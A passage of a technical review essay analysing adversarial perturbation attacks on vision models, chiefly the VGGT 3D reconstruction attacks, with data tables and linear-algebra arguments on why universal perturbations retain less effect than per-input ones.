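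In principle, a generator's strength falls between that of a universal perturbation and that of per-scene perturbations. If it can learn to ignore its input and output any fixed pattern, the best generator is at least as strong as the best universal perturbation on the training scenes. It can never beat the best perturbation for each scene, because the per-scene search could also choose any pattern the generator outputs.

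Song and colleagues' generator divides each view into small squares, shares information among the squares from all views, and computes a change for every pixel. They trained it first on single photographs from COCO, a large image collection, and then on sets of 2 to 10 frames from seven 3D datasets. A second term in the training loss penalises visible changes.

### The shifts

The table gives selected Chamfer distances. A higher value means a stronger attack. The generator's training data included COCO and CO3D (everyday objects filmed from many sides) but not ImageNet or LLFF (real scenes photographed from several positions).

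| Test images | Random noise | Universal | PGD, 20 steps | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1 view | 0.534 | 0.565 | 1.535 | 1.566 |
| ImageNet, 1 view | 0.505 | 0.556 | 1.584 | 1.611 |
| LLFF, 1 view | 0.912 | 0.940 | 1.842 | 1.975 |
| LLFF, 8 views | 0.941 | 0.980 | 1.817 | 1.857 |
| LLFF, 25 views | 0.982 | 1.043 | 1.925 | 1.910 |
| CO3D, 1 view | 0.678 | 0.673 | 1.889 | 1.995 |
| CO3D, 8 views | 0.671 | 0.671 | 1.958 | 2.011 |
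| CO3D, 25 views | 0.672 | 0.659 | 2.00 | 2.047 |

The clean error is zero because the reference is VGGT's own output on the clean images. With eight views on CO3D, the universal pattern's retained share is therefore $0.671/1.958$, or 34 per cent, but random noise has the same share. If the baseline is the error under noise instead of the clean error, the universal pattern's retained share is zero in this setting and between −1 and 7 per cent across the study's twelve combinations of dataset and view count.

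Song and colleagues call the effect of noise negligible, but it is about a third to a half of PGD's. In a separate PGD run, the shift started at 0.02 and reached 1.82 after 20 steps, so the measure can come close to zero when the images have barely changed. The noise may have been strong, but the main text gives neither its strength nor the numerical bound for the attacks. If the noise was larger than the universal pattern, equal shifts would mean that the pattern did more damage for its size.

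The bound probably allowed fairly large changes. The generator's altered images averaged 29.8 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of closeness to the original. That corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels out of 255, roughly six times the limit in the flow experiments of Schmalfuss and colleagues.

### Why the generator beats PGD

With 25 views on LLFF, PGD achieved a slightly larger shift than the generator (1.925 versus 1.910), although Song and colleagues write that the generator achieved the largest shift in every configuration. The difference is under one per cent, and they report no spread between runs, so the two are best treated as equal there.

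The generator beat PGD in the other eleven configurations, evidently because PGD had not converged. An exact per-scene search on the same loss and bound would do at least as well as the generator. On single CO3D images, PGD's shift rose from 1.442 after 10 steps to 1.889 after 20. Song and colleagues also show that PGD needs more than 25 steps to reduce the loss to 0.008, which the generator reaches in one pass.

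A loss of 0.008 means that the predicted points have almost collapsed to the origin. VGGT's training scenes were scaled so that their points lie at an average distance of 1 from the origin, and the attack leaves the predicted points at less than a hundredth of that distance. Once the collapse is complete, the Chamfer distance depends only on the clean cloud, so collapsing the points cannot raise it further. The generator's small lead therefore reflects where PGD stopped more than which attack is stronger. It is still a considerable result that a network with fixed weights comes so close to full collapse on scenes from datasets it was not trained on.

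### Single images have no second view to follow

The universal pattern was weak even on single images and did not weaken as views were added, so an inability to follow the geometry of several views does not explain its failure. On single images, its effect beyond that of noise was only 3 per cent of PGD's on COCO and 5 per cent on ImageNet. Song and colleagues write that its effect "degrades sharply in multi-view settings", but on LLFF its shift rose slightly, from 0.940 with one view to 1.043 with 25, and on CO3D it hardly changed.

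Tests of the generator's parts, averaged over one, two and four views, support the same conclusion. The simplest version, which already adapted its output to the images, caused a shift of only 0.58, close to the noise level on single photographs. Pretraining on single photographs raised the shift to 1.40, and a better output stage raised it to 1.68. Exchanging information between views added just 0.07. Adapting to the scene therefore did not guarantee success, and most of the improvement came from changes unrelated to multiple views.

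The exchange between views matters when there are many of them. Without it, the attack weakened as the number of views grew, and with 32 views VGGT still recovered fragmented but recognisable structures. This is good evidence that perturbations that differ between views need coordination, but weaker evidence about a universal pattern, because that pattern is the same in every view and there is nothing to coordinate.

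A narrower version of the explanation may still be correct. As with single-image depth networks, the fixed pattern may fail because it cannot follow the outlines of objects.

The argument concerns patterns fixed to the pixels. A pattern placed in the scene changes with the viewpoint as the scene does, and the drone patches kept 46 to 70 per cent of the per-trajectory effect. The printed discs of Ding and colleagues are a closer comparison, because their target networks also estimate camera poses from several pictures. They optimised each disc on pairs of views, and in simulation it still worked with three, five and ten. In the physical tests, the networks wrongly estimated nearly the same camera position for all five pictures. However, the disc is large and plainly visible, so its success does not show that a faint pattern over the whole image could do the same to VGGT.

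### Was the universal pattern a fair opponent?

Song and colleagues cite the 2016 method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for their universal baseline. That algorithm changes the labels a classifier predicts. VGGT does not predict labels, so the method needs a new objective and stopping rule. They report in the main text that they optimised the pattern on multi-view scenes, but they do not specify the loss, the number of scenes or how long the optimisation ran.

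Those choices can greatly change the result, even on classifiers, for which the 2016 method was designed. Poursaeed and colleagues used a generator to produce a universal pattern that changed 94.9 per cent of VGG-19's labels, compared with 84.5 per cent for the 2016 method at the same $\ell_2$ bound. On ResNet-152, the 2016 method changed more labels, 88.5 per cent compared with 79.5 per cent, so neither search is reliably stronger.

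The structure imposed on a pattern can matter more than optimisation. Ding and colleagues compared their symmetric disc with one optimised freely using the same loss. In simulation with five pictures, DUSt3R estimated the rotation to within 15 degrees for 97 per cent of camera pairs on an ordinary tabletop. That figure fell to 59 per cent on the free pattern, 46 per cent on a symmetric disc with no optimisation, and 22 per cent on the optimised symmetric disc. Testing only the free pattern would therefore have badly underestimated the effect a fixed design can have.

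A fairer test on VGGT would give Song and colleagues' generator the same random pattern for every scene, as Poursaeed and colleagues did, and keep the loss, the training scenes and the bound unchanged. Any remaining gap would then come from adapting the perturbation to each scene. Until someone runs that test, the noise-level result shows only that one universal pattern failed, and others might still work.

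### Camera pose

The pose output matters most for motion estimation, but Song and colleagues plot pose errors only for the generator, averaged over 100 CO3D scenes with eight views each. The errors grew significantly even though they had trained the generator only on the point cloud. They attribute this to the features that VGGT's outputs share. They don't report pose errors under PGD or the universal pattern, so a retained share for camera pose can't be calculated.

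The point-cloud shifts are a poor substitute because they also reflect changes in scale. If an attack only shrank a scene and its camera path to a hundredth of their size, the Chamfer distance would be large, even though rescaling would restore both. The published reconstructions also show broken shapes, so shrinking is not the whole effect, but how much of each shift comes from shrinking is unknown.

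*VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a later version of the model, which predicts cameras and depth maps but no longer outputs a point map directly, so pose and depth are the natural things to measure.

### Time and memory

PGD took 25 to 200 seconds per scene, depending on the number of views, while the generator took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Because PGD has to trace gradients back through VGGT, it used more than 30 GB of graphics memory at high view counts, while the generator stayed below 14 GB.

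The comparison excludes training, which took about 20 days on one graphics card. In that time, PGD could process roughly 9,000 to 69,000 scenes, depending on which of the reported speeds is used. The generator saves computation only if it is used to attack more scenes than that, though it also makes an attack possible when there is no time to optimise. A universal pattern would take even less computation to apply, since it only has to be added to the images.

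### Transfer between reconstruction systems

Two other attacks from 2026, tested on different systems, use only per-scene perturbations. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attacked three networks that turn a few photographs into a cloud of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, which can be rendered from new viewpoints. With two input images and a bound of 8 levels, PGD ruined the renderings. For DepthSplat, one of the three networks, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 21.1 to 6.8 decibels. In the two networks that do not receive camera poses, the attack could also shift the scene's coordinate system, so that the view was rendered from the wrong place.

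The same perturbations lost most of their effect on the other networks. Measured by the fall in signal-to-noise ratio, they did 1 to 12 per cent as much damage as a network's own perturbation. By LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, they did 18 to 49 per cent as much. Qiao and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer poorly between these models, and the signal-to-noise results clearly support this. The LPIPS results are harder to interpret without a random-noise test, because some of the added pattern may reappear in the rendered images.

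The attack in *PoInit-of-View* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) transfers much better because it targets a component that many systems share. Most reconstruction methods first run structure from motion, which matches keypoints between photographs and computes the camera poses from the matches. The attack changes pixel values by up to 16 levels in 60 per cent of a scene's photographs, so that the same spot looks different from one view to the next. On a set of real scenes, the software found poses for 24.3 per cent of the photographs, down from 93.5 per cent. The signal-to-noise ratio of renderings from two quite different systems that depend on those poses then fell by about a quarter.

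In the same comparison, attacking each view separately did no better than noise, even though the attack was adapted to the scene. This supports Song and colleagues' general point that relations between views matter. It also shows again that an attack can fail because of its objective rather than because it is universal.

The perturbations had less effect when the shared component changed. According to the supplement to *PoInit-of-View* (2026), the software found poses for 46.7 and 54.9 per cent of the altered photographs when learned matching networks replaced the hand-designed keypoints. By this measure, the perturbations kept 71 and 60 per cent of their original effect, far more than those of Qiao and colleagues kept when transferred between whole networks.

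## Why one perturbation can or cannot serve many inputs

The universal perturbation for VGGT had no clear effect beyond noise. Universal perturbations retained about an eighth of the effect of per-input perturbations on RAFT, 46 to 70 per cent on the simulated drone flights, and at least 90 per cent on body-pose networks. Differences in bounds and metrics, along with weak searches, explain part of this variation. The rest should depend on whether different inputs are sensitive to the same changes, and a linear approximation shows how.

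### Gradients that agree and gradients that cancel

If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on input $i$, a small perturbation $d$ changes that loss by about $g_i\cdot d$. Suppose two inputs have two pixels each, each pixel can change by at most 1, and the gradients are $g_1=(3,1)$ and $g_2=(3,-1)$. Lightening the first pixel raises both losses, but lightening the second raises the loss on input 1 and lowers it on input 2. The best perturbations are therefore $(1,1)$ for input 1 and $(1,-1)$ for input 2, and each raises its input's loss by $3+1=4$. The universal perturbation $(1,0)$ raises both losses by 3, which is 75 per cent of the best per-input gain. Applying input 1's perturbation to input 2 raises the loss by only $3-1=2$.

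The universal perturbation raises the loss by 3, out of a possible 3.5, on an unseen input with gradient $(3,0.5)$. It lowers the loss by 3 on another with gradient $(-3,1)$, although a perturbation made for that input would raise the loss by 4.

For any number of inputs and pixels, the retained share under a bound on each pixel is

$$R=\frac{\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|_1}{\sum_i\|g_i\|_1},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values. At each pixel, gradients with the same sign add up and gradients with opposite signs cancel. If all the values had the same size and random signs, the share for $N$ inputs would be about $0.8/\sqrt N$. That is 8 per cent for 100 inputs, and on new inputs the expected gain would be zero. The wall patches kept 46 per cent on unseen starting positions, so the flights must be sensitive to many of the same changes. (The comparison is rough, because those patches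 are too strong for a linear approximation to be accurate.)

### How many inputs the optimisation needs

In the two-pixel example, input 1's perturbation has an average gain of 3 over both inputs, the same as the universal perturbation. Optimising on many inputs helps more when the part of the gradient that the inputs share is weaker than the part specific to each input. Suppose the gradient at every pixel is 1 plus or minus 3 at random, so it is either 4 or −2. A per-input perturbation gains 3 per pixel on average. The table shows the share of that gain that a perturbation optimised on $N$ inputs keeps.

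| Inputs used | Share kept on those inputs | Share kept on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 13% |
| 10 | 38% | 22% |
| 100 | 33% | 33% |

A perturbation trained on few inputs overfits to them, so it works less well on unseen inputs. With more training inputs, its effectiveness on the two groups converges to a limit set by the part of the gradient that the inputs have in common. Adding still more inputs cannot raise its effectiveness above that limit.

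Experiments on image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) optimised universal perturbations on 500 or 10,000 images and tested them on 50,000 others. The table gives the share of labels changed, averaged over five classifiers.

| Search method | 500 images | 10,000 images |
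|---|---|---|
| Algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 28.7% | 79.0% |
| PGD on batches of images | 63.0% | 92.8% |
| Aggregated gradients | 78.6% | 95.3% |

The third method, introduced in the study, adds gradients across batches before taking the sign. Taking the sign after each batch can lose a strong signal. If two successive batches give a pixel gradients of 0.70 and −0.01, the pixel moves one step up and one step back. Adding the gradients first gives 0.69, so the pixel moves one step up. The benefit was largest with few images, and beyond a certain number the results stopped improving. The amount of data needed also depended on the network. With aggregated gradients, using 500 images instead of 10,000 made results 3 percentage points worse on AlexNet but 41 points worse on ResNet-152.

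Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, varied the network as well as the images. Before each update to the perturbation, they slightly adjusted the network's weights and then the images to lower the loss, so the perturbation had to work against harder cases. With 500 images, the share of labels changed was about 12 percentage points higher than with the previous best method, but with 10,000 images it was only about one point higher.

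In some tasks, a few dozen images are enough to optimise one perturbation that works on unseen images. *Semantic Router* (2025), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, reports that success on unseen images rose from 10 to 95 per cent in one setting when the optimisation used 50 images instead of 10. The test set had only 20 images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

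How much a perturbation overfits its training images also depends on the task. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, attacked a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. One perturbation made the network output the same chosen scene for any image. With changes limited to 10 levels out of 255, 92.7 per cent of pixels received the chosen label on the 2,975 training images and 91.0 per cent on unseen ones. A second perturbation had to remove pedestrians from the output and leave the rest unchanged, so the desired output differed from image to image. It hid all pedestrian pixels on its 1,700 training images but only 92 per cent on unseen ones.

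Using more images reduced this overfitting, as did building the perturbation from smaller repeated tiles. Each value in a tile affects many places in the image, so its gradient is a sum over places as well as over images. This may also be why Berger and colleagues' tiled stereo patterns worked better on new scenes than a full-size pattern.

For motion networks, comparing a perturbation's effect on known and unseen inputs indicates whether more data would help. The universal flow perturbations of Schmalfuss and colleagues lost little of their effect on new frames, so adding frames should hardly help, though a better search might. The wall patches of Nemcovsky and colleagues lost much more on unseen starting positions, which suggests overfitting. With many more starting positions from the same area, the retained shares on known and unseen flights should meet between 46 and 70 per cent. This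 prediction is untested because the study did not vary the number of flights.

### Directions that many inputs share

The linear approximation fails when the network's own clean output is the reference, because the error then starts at zero and has no useful gradient. The Jacobian $J_i$, a matrix that gives the effect of each pixel on each output, describes this case. If $e_i$ is the error on the clean input, a small perturbation changes the squared error to approximately

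$$\|e_i+J_i d\|^2=\|e_i\|^2+2\,e_i\cdot J_i d+\|J_i d\|^2 .$$

The middle term is the linear gain from before, and its sign depends on the error the network already makes. A patch that turns the estimated heading to the left can therefore reduce the error on a flight whose clean estimate is too far to the right. Nemcovsky and colleagues report averages, which do not show how often that happened. When $e_i$ is zero, only the last term remains. That term is the same for $d$ and $-d$, so a universal perturbation can succeed even if it pushes the output in opposite directions on different inputs.

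Adding up the last term over all inputs gives

$$\sum_i\|J_i d\|_2^2=d^\top\Big(\sum_i J_i^\top J_i\Big)d .$$

Under an $\ell_2$ bound, the best shared direction is the eigenvector of the matrix in brackets with the largest eigenvalue. For a single input, it is the top eigenvector of $J_i^\top J_i$ alone. Writing $\lambda_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue, the retained share of the squared output change is

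$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}\big(\sum_i J_i^\top J_i\big)}{\sum_i\lambda_{\max}\big(J_i^\top J_i\big)} .$$

The ratio of a shared perturbation's total effect to the total per-input effect is 1 if all $N$ inputs have the same most sensitive direction, and it cannot fall below $1/N$. Suppose that changing the first pixel by one unit produces a squared output change of 4 on input 1 and 1 on input 2, that changing the second pixel produces 1 on input 1 and 4 on input 2, and that the two effects do not interact. Each per-input perturbation then produces a change of 4, for a total of 8, while a shared perturbation produces a total of 5, so the ratio is 5/8.

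If a network were linear, every input would have the same Jacobian, and one perturbation would be best for all inputs. Per-input perturbations are more effective than universal ones because a real network's response to the same change depends on the rest of the image.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this analysis into an attack on classifiers. They stacked the Jacobians of an early layer for 64 images and searched for the perturbation that changed the layer's output most. They limited the change to each pixel and used a different norm for the output, so their solution generalises the eigenvector above. The full matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store, so they used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix without forming it. The best patterns changed 52 per cent of labels on VGG-16,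 60 per cent on VGG-19 and 44 per cent on ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the method still changed 56 per cent on VGG-19.

The patterns looked like edges, and the one made for VGG-19 changed more labels on the other two networks than their own patterns did. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all such networks learn to detect edges, so edge-like noise disrupts them all. But the linear analysis doesn't capture much of what a universal perturbation can do. On VGG-19, their method changed at most about 63 per cent of labels however many images they used, whereas aggregated gradients changed 89 per cent with 500 images and the same perturbation bound.

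For many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest change that altered a classifier's label, then extracted the 100 main directions among these changes. A random mixture of those directions changed 38 per cent of labels on other images, compared with 10 per cent for random noise of the same size and 85 per cent for their optimised universal perturbation. Per-image perturbations for classifiers therefore have a good deal in common, even when they look unrelated.

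Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*, give a guarantee based on the same idea. Let $v$ be the direction that best matches the per-input attack directions, and let $\lambda$ be the average squared cosine between $v$ and those directions. For any $c$ below $\sqrt\lambda$, a perturbation along $v$ that is $1/c$ times as long as the longest per-input one lowers the success rate by at most

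$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-c^2} .$$

In the two-pixel example, $\lambda$ is 0.9 for gradient directions, so a perturbation twice as long would lose at most 13 percentage points. The proof assumes a simple shape for the boundary between categories. It also allows either $v$ or $-v$ to be used for each input, but a universal perturbation must have the same sign for every input. For example, the inputs with gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-3,1)$ match the shared direction equally well but need opposite signs.

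A second theorem shows that, when one direction clearly dominates, the number of images needed to find $v$ grows with $1/\lambda$ but only with the logarithm of the number of pixels. In practice, 64 images worked as well as 1,024. Tasks in which inputs share a strong direction should therefore have a high retained share and need few images to find $v$.

*Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) derives upper bounds on the effect of universal perturbations from the size of the Jacobians, and reports that penalising large Jacobians during training made classifiers up to four times as robust to these perturbations. Smaller Jacobians should also weaken per-input perturbations, so this result does not show that the inputs shared fewer sensitive directions after training.

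Nemcovsky and colleagues, Schmalfuss and colleagues, and Song and colleagues did not report how closely the Jacobians or gradients of their inputs agree. The power method needs no labels, so it would also work on a pose or flow network. On VGGT, it could help explain why the universal pattern did no better than noise. If the top shared direction moved the output much further than noise of the same size, the published search was too weak. Otherwise, the scenes probably share little sensitivity to small changes.

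### Perturbations that work like features

Gradients show which changes inputs share but not why, so Park and colleagues examined the perturbations themselves, using ten broad categories such as birds and trucks. They cut small squares out of universal perturbations and tested each one alone. The squares that most often produced the intended category also looked most like it. Universal perturbations still had some effect after being shifted, whereas per-image ones fell to chance level when shifted by more than eight pixels.

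One perturbation can work on many inputs if it contains a feature that the network recognises in many places and on many backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which universal perturbations dominated the prediction and the original image acted somewhat like random noise. The segmentation attack by Metzen and colleagues fits this description too. When they gave the network the perturbation without a photograph, the output strongly resembled the chosen street scene.

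Per-image perturbations also evidently contain many faint signals that are useful for classification, and few of these remain when even a small group of images shares one perturbation. Park and colleagues trained new networks on images whose labels matched only the added perturbation, then tested them on ordinary photographs. Accuracy was 74.5 per cent after training on per-image perturbations and 23.2 per cent after training on universal ones; guessing would give about 10 per cent. When they optimised each perturbation on a small group of images, accuracy fell to 57 per cent for groups of two and 34 per cent for groups of 16.

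Optimising perturbations on a single narrow category, such as one breed of dog, raised accuracy only to 27.1 per cent. Photographs of the same breed still differ in pose, position and background, so similar content may matter less than similar pixels in similar places. However, this test measures how much the perturbations reveal about the categories, not how much damage they do.

### Patches and blank areas

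A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so hand-drawn stripes could give FlowNetC the same false matches in every scene. A whole-image perturbation is added to pixels that differ in every input, but it can act like a patch where the image is blank. This fits the perturbation's stronger effect on dark, uniform areas in the flow tests and on sky in the stereo tests. It fits the damage on vegetation in the stereo tests less well, because vegetation has plenty of texture, though leaves may be hard to match for other reasons.

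Two predictions follow for motion estimation. On the same network and frame pairs, switching from per-input to universal perturbations should weaken a patch attack proportionally less than a whole-image attack. The switch should also weaken a whole-image attack proportionally less in blank areas than in textured ones. The flow studies test neither prediction, because none compares universal with per-input patches or reports how much the attack weakens in each region.

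### The same scene and new scenes

The wall patches had two advantages over the whole-image perturbations for flow. They replaced part of the image, and all the flights approached the same wall. The published results don't show how much each advantage contributed, because no test moved the patch to another street. If the patch works by creating false matches within its own area, it should keep much of its effect in front of another building, but the effect should fall sharply if it depends on how the pattern combines with the surrounding windows and shadows.

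In other tasks, a universal perturbation can still work on new footage. The stereo patterns worked on rendered scenes, and the fixed-scene perturbation of Metzen and colleagues still produced the chosen label for 78 per cent of pixels on a second collection of street images. Both were trained on thousands of varied images, while the wall patches were trained with one wall and ten starting positions.

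The universal attack already computes gradients for different flights, and comparing them would show how quickly their similarity falls as the distance between flights grows. If it fell sharply between starting positions a few metres apart, the same perturbation would be unlikely to work in another street.

### Recognition and matching

If the feature account is right, a shared pattern should also mislead recognition networks more easily than matching networks. The results for segmentation and body pose fit this prediction, but the low retained share for single-image depth does not. One reason may be that per-image depth perturbations follow object outlines, where the gradients of different images mostly cancel when summed.

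The continuous error measure may be another reason, but such measures do not always favour per-input attacks. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) presents perturbations that stop image generators from editing a photograph properly. It reports that a universal perturbation optimised on 10,000 images changed the edited results about as much as three image-specific methods did. The universal perturbation scored 0.606 on LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference, compared with 0.490 to 0.584 for the others. However, the methods have different objectives, so the comparison does not cleanly measure how much of a per-input attack's effect a universal perturbation retains.

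Segmentation and optical flow allow a closer comparison, because both attacks aimed for the same output whatever the input: a fixed street scene for segmentation and zero flow for optical flow. With a bound of 2 levels, 61 per cent of pixels in unseen images got the target segmentation label, while universal perturbations of similar size erased only about 11 per cent of RAFT's flow. This seems to favour the recognition explanation, but the true difference is smaller than these figures suggest, because two street scenes already agree on many pixels, with road below and sky above. Metzen and colleagues do not report that starting agreement.

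*Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) points out that the usual objectives depend on the task and are not easy to extend to regression, which is another reason for caution about applying results from classifiers to motion networks. A low share on a regression network may therefore reflect an unsuitable objective.

If a universal perturbation works as a dominant feature, it should also make a network's outputs more alike across inputs. Body-pose networks often predicted nearly the same wrong pose for different people, and the printed discs of Ding and colleagues led networks to place five cameras in nearly the same position. In odometry, the equivalent would be the same false turn at every step, which would add up over a flight. Nemcovsky and colleagues report accumulated deviations, not single-step errors, so it is unknown whether their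 patches work this way.

VGGT would allow a more direct comparison of recognition and matching, because one network estimates depth, camera pose and point tracks between views. Researchers could optimise universal and per-scene perturbations separately for each output, using the same images and the same bound on perturbation size. If matching makes it difficult for one perturbation to serve many scenes, the universal perturbation should retain a smaller share of the per-scene perturbation's effect on point tracks than on depth from a single view.
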